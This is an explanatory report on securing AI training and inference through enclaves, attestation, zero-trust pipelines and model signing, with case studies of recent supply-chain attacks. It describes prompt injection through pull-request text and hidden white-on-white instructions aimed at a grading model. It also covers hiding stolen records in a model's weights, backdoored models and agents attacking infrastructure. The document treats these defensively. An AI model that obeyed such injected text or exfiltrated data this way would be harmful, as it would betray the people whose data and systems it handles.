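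*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) examines whether outsiders could confirm that Apple does not train models on users' requests. Apple publishes the software as binaries, the machine code that the servers run, but without reproducible builds. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild it from source code and get the same result, so they have to analyse the binaries directly. Apple may also delay publishing some binaries by up to 90 days in specified circumstances. Even if source and binary matched perfectly, reviewers would also have to check the model's weights, its configuration, the tools it can call, and everything that leaves the server. A program with legitimate access to the prompt could compute a training update from it, and attestation would still correctly show that Apple had approved the program.

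The paper does not accuse Apple of doing this. It argues that "cannot learn from your data" is a claim about what the code does, while attestation only shows which code is running. The same gap remains now that Apple also runs Private Cloud Compute on Google's cloud, where it combines evidence from Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware. Involving several chipmakers makes it harder for one of them to cheat alone, but an approved program could still learn from the prompts.

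Apple can therefore fairly claim that it cannot secretly read prompts using software it has published, provided that the hardware is not compromised and someone competent inspects the software. It could still approve new software that reads prompts, but its devices would refuse to use that software unless it appeared in the public log, where a researcher might notice it. This is considerably better protection than a privacy policy. A service with neither a public log nor outside review offers much less, even on identical hardware.

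Smaller services have adopted the approach too. Unmitigated Risk describes Confer, a chat service from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike that runs its models in enclaves and lets users check them by remote attestation. Providers of the most capable commercial models were slower to follow. *Agentic Witnessing* (April 2026) said they would likely "soon" offer instances that support confidential computing.

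### Training together on data that nobody may share

The hospital's data and the developer's weights have to be in one place before training can start. If a second hospital joins, the three parties distrust each other as well as the cloud company. *HE-OFT* (2026) lists the usual obstacles to pooling records: data protection law restricts sharing between institutions, competitors resist it, and giving all the records to whoever runs the training machines raises the same objections.

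The common alternative is federated learning, in which each institution trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal the records. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that an enclave could in theory avoid this leak by pooling the raw data and exposing only the trained model. This would also avoid federated learning's extra complexity and computation, and its loss of model quality.

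For the hospital and the developer, a joint run could work like this:

1. They agree on one training program and on everything that may leave the enclave. Both review the code, and both record its hash.
2. Each party encrypts its own data and runs its own key server. Both servers' policies name the same program and require confidential mode on the GPU.
3. The cloud company starts the enclave. If either key server refuses it, the run cannot start, because the program needs both keys.
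4. The program trains the model. It encrypts any intermediate copies of the weights before writing them to disk.
5. The program encrypts the finished weights to a key that the parties agreed on beforehand.

A second hospital would add a third key server, and the other parties would not have to trust it. The main attraction of this arrangement is that no neutral party has to hold all the data.

The last step is the most difficult because the developer owns the model and will expect to receive the finished weights. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and a dishonest developer could also hide records in the weights deliberately. Suppose the model has 8 billion weights and the training program stores patient data in the last bit of each one. The predictions would probably change very little, but the weights would carry 8 billion hidden bits out of the enclave. This is one gigabyte,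 enough for 100,000 patient records of 10 kilobytes each.

The hospital can guard against this by reading the training program closely before approving it. It can also insist that neither side gets the finished weights in readable form. The training program would encrypt them to a key that only an approved serving program can obtain, so doctors could use the model but nobody could copy it. *HE-OFT* also requires that no party holds the model in plaintext, partly because a model trained on health records may itself be regulated.

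Even when an enclave hides a model's weights, the model can reveal one party's private input in its answer to another, as Duddu and He (2026) found in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. In their prototype, they train the model to resist requests that try to extract private text, and a separate module checks each answer for private information and rewrites it if necessary. They report negligible leakage, with a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. However, the module has to recognise what counts as private, so the hospital would have to test it on its own records.

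Other designs avoid putting the whole job in an enclave, but they suit this case less well. In *HE-OFT*, each institution fine-tunes small additions to a shared model on its own premises, and the additions are then combined under homomorphic encryption. Every participant needs a copy of the shared model, so HE-OFT uses a public one. The developer would not hand out its proprietary weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a prototype that trains on ordinary GPUs at full speed while making cryptographic commitments, which fix what was computed so that nobody can change it later. Enclaves on ordinary processors then check parts of the work, which can show a customer that the training followed the agreed procedure. But the training takes place outside any enclave, where the cloud company can read the records.

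The tools for a modest joint training run now exist, because Confidential Space has supported one H100 GPU per VM since April 2026. But Gekker and colleagues note that current efforts focus mainly on inference, and they list frameworks for confidential fine-tuning among the projects still to be done. For large models that need many servers, joint training in enclaves is still closer to a research plan than a product.

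### Proving to an outsider which model produced an output

Users of a hosted model normally take the provider's word for which model answered. A provider could save money by sending some requests to a smaller model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also describes a provider that bills for more tokens than it processed. Unlike substitution, overbilling does not affect the answers.

Users can test for model substitution by sending questions and studying the replies, but this is unreliable if the provider chooses its substitute carefully. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), many stronger checks need access to the model's internals, which hosted services do not provide. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) proposed enclaves as a solution and reported relatively low overhead in a test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100.

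An enclave can produce evidence about a single answer by putting a hash of the exchange into its quote. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the basic construction. For a program with measurement m, an input x and an output r, the enclave computes

```
d = H(x, r)
```

and the hardware signs m and d together. The person checking the quote verifies the signature, compares m with the measurement of the expected program, and recomputes d from the input and output. If someone edits the output afterwards, d no longer matches. If someone runs a different program, m no longer matches.

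This is not yet proof of which model ran. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend for protecting weights, the measured program is a generic loader that works with any model. The provider could load a cheap model into it, and m would stay the same. The loader therefore has to hash the weights as well and include the result in what the hardware signs:

```
d = H(H(weights), x, r)
```

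A hash of a model's weights identifies them without revealing them, so the developer can publish it. In their prototype, Duddu and He attest such a hash, then produce a proof that binds the model, the inputs and the prompt to each output.

*AEX* (2026) makes the more modest proposal that a trusted party sign a link between a request and its answer, along with any changes made to either on the way. A user can then show that nobody altered the answer in transit, but the signature does not establish which model produced it.

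*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to public funding. An agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals wants to keep the model and its scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. But a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency used the model and rubric it had announced.

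Under his proposal, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software in a public log, so that it cannot quietly change the list later. For each application, the enclave then signs a bundle containing the output, the measurements, a timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text that the model received, and the full input and output. An auditor can compare the bundle with the published list without seeing the model. A human panel still decides which applicants receive funding.

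Bicakci acknowledges that this proves little, since a biased model or a bad rubric will pass every check. He also warns that an agency should not control the list that its own conduct will be judged against.

Another weak point in his design is that the agency cleans up the application before it enters the enclave. This step removes hidden text, such as white letters on a white page that instruct the model to give a top score, but it could also remove something important. The bundle contains hashes of the text before and after, but a hash cannot show whether the change was fair. To check this, the auditor would have to repeat the clean-up on the original file, which works only if the agency discloses the exact procedure. Moving the step into the enclave would be safer, but the enclave would then have to process files that applicants might have crafted to attack it.

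The hospital might want the same evidence. If a patient dies after the model rated the risk as low, a signed bundle would show which version of the model gave that rating and what input it received, but not whether a better model would have rated the risk differently.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found no vendor offering certificates that tie each output to its input, weights and enclave. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' reasoning, but those signatures cover intermediate steps and do not certify the whole process. Mithril Security's AICert, a related tool for tracing how a model was trained, was still under development in August 2025, and RAND advised against using it in production.

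### How security experts rank confidential computing

The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities. The top three are, in order, a national strategy to deter theft of AI assets, sharing information about incidents, and frameworks for what AI agents are permitted to do.

The ranking comes from a small group. The researchers interviewed five experts to draw up a preliminary list of about 60 projects, then held a workshop with 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants scored each project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them, so the gap between a 4 and a 5 counts for far more than any other.

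Confidential computing scored 42.73, which is exactly the average if eleven people voted and four gave it a 5 while seven gave it a 4. If one of the four had given it a 4 instead, the average would have fallen to 34.5 and confidential computing would have dropped from fourth to ninth in the published ranking, so its precise position means little. The experts' broad agreement that it matters is more informative, since its scores varied less than those of any of the other 19 projects for which the paper publishes figures.

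They were much less encouraging about its cost-effectiveness. Seven further experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. The formula was

```
cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))
```

Confidential computing scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20. The highest score, 2.29, went to creating a public collection of AI security resources, which scored only 8.75 for importance. The formula estimates what one more project would add to the field, and confidential computing scores low because it is difficult and many others are already working on it. The low score does not mean that enclaves are a poor investment for a hospital or a developer.

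Several of the researchers have an interest in the result because they work for Irregular, which advises AI companies on security. Under its former name, Irregular wrote the confidential inference paper with Anthropic, which the agenda cites as evidence that leading companies consider the technology essential. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias and told them about the conflict. The researchers acknowledge that they recruited mainly through their own professional networks.

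## How do zero-trust principles apply to the pipeline that builds and trains a model?

The hospital's check on the container image's hash does not protect against malicious code that an attacker inserted into the training program before the developer built the image. The developer and the hospital therefore also have to secure the CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and releases their code, datasets and models.

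Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security*, a NIST guide numbered SP 800-204D, apply zero trust to such pipelines. Zero trust usually concerns who may reach a server or an application. In a pipeline, the protected files also move from one repository to another and change on the way, so Chandramouli and colleagues ask for at least four things:

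1. Every person and program that builds, packages or deploys software proves its identity, and receives permissions according to company policy.
2. The pipeline verifies the digital signatures on files and on the repositories that store them.
3. It repeats these checks throughout, because a file passes through several repositories before release.
4. It verifies the inputs and outputs of each build step, to confirm that the expected component did the right work.

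In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten recommendations on protecting the data that trains and runs AI systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the data supply chain among the three main risks because developers often take large datasets from outside. The broadest guidance is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which NCSC New Zealand published in March 2026. Agencies from eight countries, including the NSA, endorse it.

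### What makes a model pipeline different

A reviewer cannot read a change to 8 billion weights the way they would read a twenty-line change to a program. NCSC New Zealand warns of backdoors that make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger and perform normally otherwise, so a poisoned model may pass every test the hospital runs.

Training also takes far longer than an ordinary build, which finishes in minutes. Suppose the hospital's job runs for ten days on a cluster of machines that several teams may share. If its credential expires every hour, the job has to renew it about 240 times, so the machine nearly always holds a valid one. Short-lived credentials then protect mainly against an attacker who steals a copy to use elsewhere, since one who stays on the machine can keep using fresh credentials until the job ends.

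Much machine-learning code is first written in a notebook, an interactive document in which a researcher runs pieces of code in any order, often under their own login. Nobody reviews that code before it runs on the data. Chandramouli and colleagues advise against trusting developers' workstations as part of the build, because attackers can compromise them, and the same reasoning applies to notebooks. In the running example, researchers could use notebooks on mock records, and only a job built from reviewed code would receive the real ones.

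Finally, most developers download some of their datasets and pretrained models. A checksum shows that a file matches what its publisher released, but NCSC New Zealand points out that it cannot detect changes made before publication. The agency recommends storing outside data on a dedicated, isolated system, scanning it there, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. It also recommends keeping a registry of the model versions the organisation has tested and approved.

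### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code when they are loaded. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save models in PyTorch (the most widely used machine-learning library), stores an object's data along with instructions for rebuilding the object. One of those instructions calls a function named in the file, with arguments that the file supplies. An attacker can name a function that runs operating system commands, which then run as soon as somebody loads the file. The model may still work normally, so the victim has no reason to suspect an attack.

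Weight-only formats such as safetensors avoid this. A safetensors file contains only a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers, so the loader has nothing to execute. PyTorch can also block calls to unfamiliar functions when it loads a pickle file, and recent versions do so by default. NCSC New Zealand recommends both approaches and says they rarely have significant downsides. Scanning is a weaker defence. The agency cites 2025 research in which malicious model files still got past the checks of popular sharing platforms.

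Weight-only files don't remove every risk from an outside model. Many models come with scripts for installation or for preparing inputs, and these can be malicious. The weights can also hide pieces of malware, although another program has to extract and run them. A backdoor in the model's behaviour is stored in the weights themselves, so changing the file format doesn't remove it.

A sensible rule for the developer would be to open each outside model once, on an isolated machine without network access or credentials, convert it to a weight-only file, throw away the rest, and record the new file's hash in the registry. Every later job would load only files from the registry.

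### Workload identity in place of stored keys

Pipelines have traditionally kept permanent passwords and keys so that build jobs can upload packages or read storage buckets. Anyone who copies such a key can use it from anywhere until somebody notices. Chandramouli and colleagues want pipelines to scan code for keys before accepting it, because a key that has reached a repository may already have leaked.

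Workload identity federation lets a job get credentials without a stored key. When the job starts, the build service issues it a signed token that describes the job. The job exchanges this token for a short-lived credential, as the training program does in Confidential Space. Unlike an attestation token, the build service's token contains no hardware evidence about the machine.

Suppose the developer keeps its code on GitHub, in the repository `icu-model` under the account `meddev`, and builds with GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. One job builds the training image and needs to upload it. The policy below, shown in a simplified layout, gives that job one permission. Its condition is written in the same language as the hospital's Confidential Space policy.

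```
Accept tokens from:  GitHub Actions
Audience:            icu-build-pool
Condition:
  assertion.sub == 'repo:meddev/icu-model:environment:build-image' &&
  assertion.ref == 'refs/heads/main' &&
  assertion.workflow_ref ==
    'meddev/icu-model/.github/workflows/build.yml@refs/heads/main' &&
  assertion.event_name == 'push'
Permission:          upload images to the store "training-images"
```

The `sub` field, or subject, identifies the repository and the job's environment, a label that the developer gives to this job alone. The `ref` line requires the job to run from the main branch. The `workflow_ref` line requires the job to be defined in the build file, so a job in a new file can't qualify by using the same label. The last line requires that a change to the branch started the job, which excludes jobs triggered by an outsider's proposed change.

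Developers often want one policy to cover several jobs, and loosen the match on the subject to achieve it. Here someone has replaced the whole condition with `assertion.sub.startsWith('repo:meddev')`:

| Subject in the token | Who controls the job | Exact policy | Loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `repo:meddev/icu-model:environment:build-image` | The build job, if the other fields match too | Accepts | Accepts |
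| `repo:meddev/icu-model:ref:refs/heads/experiment` | Anyone who can add a branch | Rejects | Accepts |
| `repo:meddev/website:ref:refs/heads/main` | The developer's web team | Rejects | Accepts |
| `repo:meddev-labs/test:ref:refs/heads/main` | A stranger who registered the account `meddev-labs` | Rejects | Accepts |

The stranger's token is genuine, because GitHub signs tokens for all its customers' jobs. Checking the audience doesn't keep the stranger out either, because a job can request a token for any audience. Adding a slash, to make `repo:meddev/`, excludes the stranger but still admits every branch and repository in the developer's account.

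Under the loose policy, the stranger can upload an image to the store that the hospital's job uses. If the hospital's policy checks only the image's location and tag, not its digest, the stranger's code then gets the patient records.

### Separate identities for each job

A single "pipeline" account that can do everything would defeat the purpose of federation. The developer and the hospital can instead give each job its own identity:

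| Job | What its identity may do |
|---|---|
| Build | Upload one training image |
| Training | Read the training records and starting weights, write encrypted copies of the weights |
| Evaluation | Read the finished weights and the test records, write scores |
| Release | Add a model with passing scores to the registry |
| Serving | Read one approved model |

Separating training from evaluation prevents an attack specific to machine learning, in which the training job reads the test records and trains on them. This can also happen through a bug, and either way the model's test scores will far overstate its performance on new data. A compromised evaluation program can write false scores but cannot alter the weights. The release job has no access to the patient records or the test records, so malware in a packaging tool cannot steal patient data.

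Training and evaluation jobs handle real records, so they should have to pass remote attestation as well as prove their identity.

### Fresh machines and closed networks

Each job should start on a new machine and leave nothing behind, so that malware from one job can't carry over to the next. Chandramouli and colleagues also recommend that the repository run an outside contributor's code in a sandbox without network access, privileges or secrets, or hold it until a maintainer approves it.

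A fresh machine protects less than it seems to if it loads files from a shared cache. Caches are tempting in machine learning because the GPU libraries alone can take up several gigabytes. But if a stranger's job can write to a cache that the release job reads, it can tamper with the files used in the release. No job should read a cache written by a less trusted one.

Default-deny egress means a machine may open outgoing connections only to destinations on a list. The hospital's training job needs to reach the storage service, the key service and the verifier. If malware in a library tries to send the records to its author's server, the network drops the connection. The developer should restrict the job to particular storage buckets, because an attacker can rent a bucket from the same company, and a rule that allows the whole service would let the malware send the records there.

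This rule protects the hospital from outsiders more than from the developer. In Confidential Space, the developer is the operator and controls the network rules, so a dishonest developer could open the firewall. To protect itself from the developer, the hospital has to rely on its review of the training program and the addresses the program contacts.

### Approval, admission and logging

Two-person approval protects against a stolen account or a malicious employee. Under SP 800-204D, even developers with the right to approve changes may not approve their own. In a model pipeline, a second person should approve new datasets, new entries in the model registry, and edits to the access policies, as well as code changes. Reviewers cannot check a model by reading its weights, so they would approve the model's hash together with its test scores and training record.

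Before a model serves any patient, an admission check decides whether it may start. Chandramouli and colleagues suggest a policy that admits a container image only if the approved build process made it and it was recently scanned for vulnerabilities. They also describe a "build horizon", an age limit beyond which code may not launch. For the hospital's model, the check would also require that the weights' hash is in the registry and that the file uses a weight-only format. This stops an attacker who replaces the weights file in storage but leaves the container untouched.

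The admission check usually runs on the cluster itself, so whoever administers the cluster can turn it off. Under NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, an administrator can still start an unapproved container, but it fails attestation and doesn't receive the key to the model. NVIDIA says its design does not cover flaws in the application or the security of network connections, so the other controls remain necessary.

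The pipeline should also log every grant and refusal of access, with the job's identity, the code version and the file's hash. Jobs should be able to add entries to this log but not change them. Logs rarely stop an attack, but they make recovery faster. When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call many different language models, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gave customers scripts that search their build logs for jobs that had installed those versions. A company without logs would have had to assume that its jobs had installed them and replace every credential.

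### How the controls would have fared against real attacks

NCSC New Zealand mentions a 2024 compromise of an unnamed library that installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on users' machines. The description fits Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library that attackers compromised in December 2024. They opened pull requests (proposals to change a project's code), and a badly configured workflow ran commands hidden in them. The commands planted files in a build cache, and the release job then packed the malware into new versions on PyPI, the main store for Python packages. Separate caches would have prevented this, but code review would not have, because the malicious code never entered the source. The attackers later published more malicious versions with a permanent publishing token that still worked although the project had moved to workload identity. Adopting workload identity helps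 only if the project also deletes the old keys.

In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their builds. Most users referred to it by a version tag, a label that its maintainers can move. The attackers moved the tags to malicious code, which copied secrets from the build machine's memory into the build logs, where anyone could read them if the project was public. Users who had pinned the add-on to an exact version by its hash kept the safe code. Default-deny egress, which blocks outbound connections except those on an approved list, could also have stopped the attack, because the malicious code had to download a script from Gist, GitHub's code-sharing service, before it could read the machine's memory. A list that allowed everything on GitHub would have let the download through. Short-lived credentials would have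 limited the damage, since many would have expired before anyone found them.

Attackers used the same trick a year later on Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to Trend Micro, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in late February 2026 to steal a permanent access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, so the attackers may have seen the new ones too. On March 19, a group called TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to a program that steals credentials. Hartman and Johnson (2026) report that thousands of pipelines ran that program during routine scans that day.

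Aqua should never have let an outside pull request run in a job that could read the token, and a short-lived credential would have expired before March 19. Trivy users who had pinned the add-on by hash were protected. Buying or installing more security tools would not have helped, because the attack came through Trivy, which is itself a security tool.

Five days later the attack reached LiteLLM. The company believes the attack began with the Trivy scan in its own pipeline. The evidence it had by late March suggested that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. Integrity360, a security firm, reports that they used a stolen PyPI token. With workload identity, there would have been no permanent token to steal, and a scanning job without access to the publishing credentials could not have leaked them. LiteLLM now plans to run unit tests, integration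 tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, and to publish with short-lived credentials.

The malicious LiteLLM versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain chosen to look like the company's own. A training machine with default-deny egress would have blocked that connection, while a firewall rule that blocked only suspicious-looking names might well have allowed it.

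Accounts differ on how long the danger lasted. LiteLLM says it lasted about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but in Integrity360's timeline researchers discovered the attack only at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 to check whether they are affected, and it is safer to search that longer window.

At the end of April, attackers struck closer to the hospital's training job by publishing a malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, a library that simplifies training neural networks. The developer warned on April 30 that the code appeared to harvest credentials, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pytorch-Lightning package*. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the code ran as soon as a program imported the library, then downloaded a JavaScript runtime to execute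 the main payload.

Default-deny egress would have blocked that download. The enclave's measurements would have helped only if the library was part of the container image. The digest would then cover the library, so a malicious version would change the digest and the hospital would at least have to approve a new image. Many training containers, however, install their packages when they start. The digest then matches whichever version they install, and the malware runs beside the patient records in an enclave that passed attestation. The hospital should refuse any training image that fetches code after launch.

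### The TanStack attack

The maintainers of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages for building web applications, had already adopted several of these controls. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, every maintainer used two-factor login, and the project published through workload identity so that it had no permanent token to steal. Yet the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records that on May 11, 2026, attackers used the project's legitimate identity to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

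The attack went like this:

1. The attackers made a copy of the project's repository under a different name, and opened a harmless-looking pull request from it.
2. The project used a GitHub trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs a job with the main project's privileges when an outsider proposes a change. The job ran the attackers' code, which planted malicious files in the shared build cache.
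3. Maintainers later merged unrelated changes. According to InfoQ (2026), the release pipeline then loaded the poisoned cache, and the malware ran during the tests.
4. The malware took the job's short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish.

An exact federation policy would have accepted this token, because it came from the right repository, branch and job. The attackers had not modified the publishing workflow. Two-factor login did not help, because nobody logged in. Default-deny egress would not have stopped the publishing either, because a release job has to reach the package store. The malicious packages also had valid provenance statements, which are signed records of how a build system made a file.

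Two controls probably would have stopped the attack. The first, which SP 800-204D had called for two years earlier, was to run outside contributions without privileges or hold them for approval. The second was to give the tests and the publishing step separate identities. If the tests had run in a job that could not request a publishing token, the malware would have found none in memory. A human approval between the tests and the publishing step might have caught the attack, but only if the approver had a reason to be suspicious, and the source code looked normal.

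The harm spread to TanStack's users, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and was hit the same day. Outside investigators began work on June 1 and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to its users.

### AI agents in the pipeline

AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, now write code, fix failed builds and launch training runs. Many of them work under the login of the person who started them, so the logs record the agent's actions as that person's. An agent needs its own identity, with permissions limited to one task and an expiry time.

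An agent also reads text that strangers write. NCSC New Zealand describes indirect prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats part of its data as an instruction. If the developer's agent reviews pull requests, an attacker can put instructions in a pull request's description. The developer should therefore give the agent no more permissions than they would give the least trusted person whose text it reads. An agent that reads public pull requests may comment on them, but it shouldn't hold a publishing token or be able to access patient records.

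Two-person approval needs to change too when agents write code. If an engineer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, only one person has looked at the code, so a second engineer should review it. The same applies if one agent writes the change and another agent from the same provider approves it, since the same attack may work on both.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. That is reason enough to treat any agent in a pipeline as an untrusted identity. Gekker and colleagues rank threat modelling fifth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, and the threats they think are worth modelling include agents that attack the infrastructure they run on.

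### What the controls cost

Chandramouli and colleagues warn that a company can't introduce all these measures at once without a great deal of disruption and expense, but they give no figures. Some of the delays are easy to estimate. A fresh machine that downloads a 140 GB model at 1 GB per second waits two minutes and 20 seconds. That is negligible in a ten-day training run, but a test that runs 50 times a day would spend almost two hours downloading. Developers will want a cache to avoid this, and someone will have to make sure untrusted jobs can't write to it.

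Zero-trust controls also create recurring work and delays. The developer has to update the list of allowed network destinations whenever a job needs a new service, and an incomplete list could stop a training run days after it started. Requiring a second person's approval delays urgent fixes when that person is unavailable. Each new job needs its own identity and policy, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to reuse an old policy and loosen its subject condition to cover the new job.

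Pinning also delays security fixes, because a pinned library doesn't change until somebody updates the pin. One compromise is to refuse any package version less than, say, a week old. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI removed the same day, but it would also delay genuine fixes by a week. It would not have helped with Trivy, where the attackers redirected old version tags. The build horizon in SP 800-204D sets the opposite limit, forcing out code that is too old. A pipeline can use both limits, as long as someone can make an exception for an urgent patch.

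Neither SP 800-204D nor the eight-country guidance measures how much such controls reduce successful attacks. The incidents are a biased sample, because attacks that a control stops seldom make the news. The LiteLLM incident comes closest to a controlled comparison, but only for version pinning. Anyone who installed the library without specifying a version while the malicious releases were available could receive the credential stealer. The company reports that customers who ran its official Docker image, which pins its dependencies, were not affected.

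## How can approved code be traced back to reviewed source, data and weights?

The digest in the hospital's access policy identifies the developer's training image, but a reviewer who has read the source code can't tell from the digest whether the image was built from that code. Google Cloud expects data owners to have audited the image themselves.

Auditing the image directly is impractical because it consists mostly of compiled machine code and libraries. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of enclave software, describes an alternative in which people review the source code, a reproducible build connects that source to the binary, and attestation connects the binary to the running service.

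### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source, libraries, tools and settings always produce the same file, bit for bit. The hospital can then rebuild the image from the source it reviewed and compare the digests. If they match, the hospital doesn't need to trust the machine the developer used to build the image.

Most builds are not reproducible. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists the usual causes: compilers embed timestamps, parallel jobs finish in varying order, and linkers record file paths. One such component changes the image's digest. Projects can fix this with enough effort. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that a decade of work has made over 96% of the packages in one release of the Linux distribution Debian reproducible. But *They don't care about this* found that reproducible builds are still the exception among enclave systems.

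A match doesn't rule out all tampering. If the hospital and the developer use the same malicious compiler or library, they will get identical malicious images.

### Provenance statements and the SLSA levels

If the hospital cannot rebuild the image, it can rely on the build system's provenance statement. The usual yardstick for such statements is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification. Its current version is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025. SLSA grades builds as follows:

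| Build level | Requirement | Who can still forge the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no statement to forge |
| 1 | A provenance statement, which may be unsigned | Almost anyone |
| 2 | A hosted build platform writes and signs the statement | Someone who attacks the build, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Someone who finds a serious flaw in the platform, or the company that runs it |

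The TanStack attack, in which a poisoned cache let an outsider's job influence the release job, shows why Level 3 requires separation.

A SLSA level describes one build and doesn't measure code quality. It also doesn't cover dependencies, so a Level 3 image can contain a Level 0 library. SLSA excluded dependencies because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had. Version 1.2 adds a separate Source Track, which grades how a project controls and records changes to its source code. SLSA's working draft *Tracks* would add a track for vetting outside libraries and another for checking the machines that run the builds.

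SLSA does not require reproducible builds. One attack can compromise every rebuilder that runs the same vulnerable software, and a company with closed source would have to show its code to several outsiders. In the running example, the developer could let the hospital rebuild the image under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer refuses, the hospital has to trust the build platform.

### Signatures and public logs

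Sigstore is a free system for signing software without a permanent key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the signer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore ties the signature to that identity, and a public log records both. A build job can log in with its workload identity, so the pipeline has no permanent signing key that a thief could copy. The hospital must check who signed as well as whether the signature is valid, because a stranger can also get a valid Sigstore signature.

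The log is append-only, which means that its operator cannot change or delete an old entry without detection. It stores entries in a tree of hashes. For four entries, the top hash, or root, is

```
root = H( H(H(e1) || H(e2)) || H(H(e3) || H(e4)) )
```

To prove that e3 is in the log, the operator supplies two hashes, H(e4) and H(H(e1) || H(e2)). The hospital computes the root from these hashes and e3, then compares it with the root the operator published. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries covered, so a log with a billion entries needs only 30 hashes. The operator can also prove that today's log contains yesterday's entries unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show the hospital one log and everyone else another without being caught, unless the hospital and the others compare roots.

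The log doesn't prevent a malicious release, but it leaves public evidence of one. According to the *Security and Privacy FAQ* of Tinfoil, a confidential AI company, Tinfoil's client software compares the measurements in an enclave's quote with those in the Sigstore record of a public build, and sends no data if they differ. If a government forced Tinfoil to install a backdoor, the altered enclave would either fail this check or appear in the log. This is the vendor's own account. A log entry protects users only if someone examines the new code before users send their data.

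### Signing weights and datasets

A model is usually a folder of files, and someone can change its behaviour without touching the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a signature format for the whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in June 2025. A signing tool hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the list. The files can include weights, configuration, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. The signer can use Sigstore, a company certificate or an ordinary key.

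Publishers often sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a model's input. People often edit these templates after signing. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper notes that open model hubs rarely do this.

A developer's signature also doesn't cover the compressed copies that many people run. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and someone else then compresses them to about four bits each so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This step, called quantization, produces a new file. The person who made it can sign it, but that signature shows only who made the file. As Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest person can sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

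Recomputing a compressed model file from the original weights would show whether it came from them. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common compressed format, and found model files in 198. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data were available. But none of the 198 recorded the compiler, its settings and the processor type, which GGUF has no field for, and only 19 named the version of the quantization software.

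Those details matter because processors round differently. To compute a × b + c, some round once at the end and others round after each operation. The tiny difference can change the scale that the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight published files and succeeded with only one using the published descriptions. With the right compiler setting and the exact format of each block of weights, they reproduced seven on one type of processor. In their test of one model, making all builds round the same way had no measurable effect on quality.

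The developer can avoid most of this trouble by compressing its own model in a pipeline job that records these settings, then signing both the original and compressed versions.

### From commit to key release

For the hospital's training job, the chain starts with a commit (a saved version of the source code) and ends with the release of the keys.

| Step | Who could still cheat |
|---|---|
| Two engineers at the developer and a reviewer for the hospital approve one commit | An author who hides a flaw that all of them miss, or the maintainer of a library |
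| A hosted builder fetches that commit and the pinned libraries, and builds the image on a fresh machine | The company that runs the builder, or an attacker who breaks into it |
| The builder signs a provenance statement | Anyone who can use the builder's signing identity |
| Sigstore adds the statement to its log | An attacker, if nobody reads the entries |
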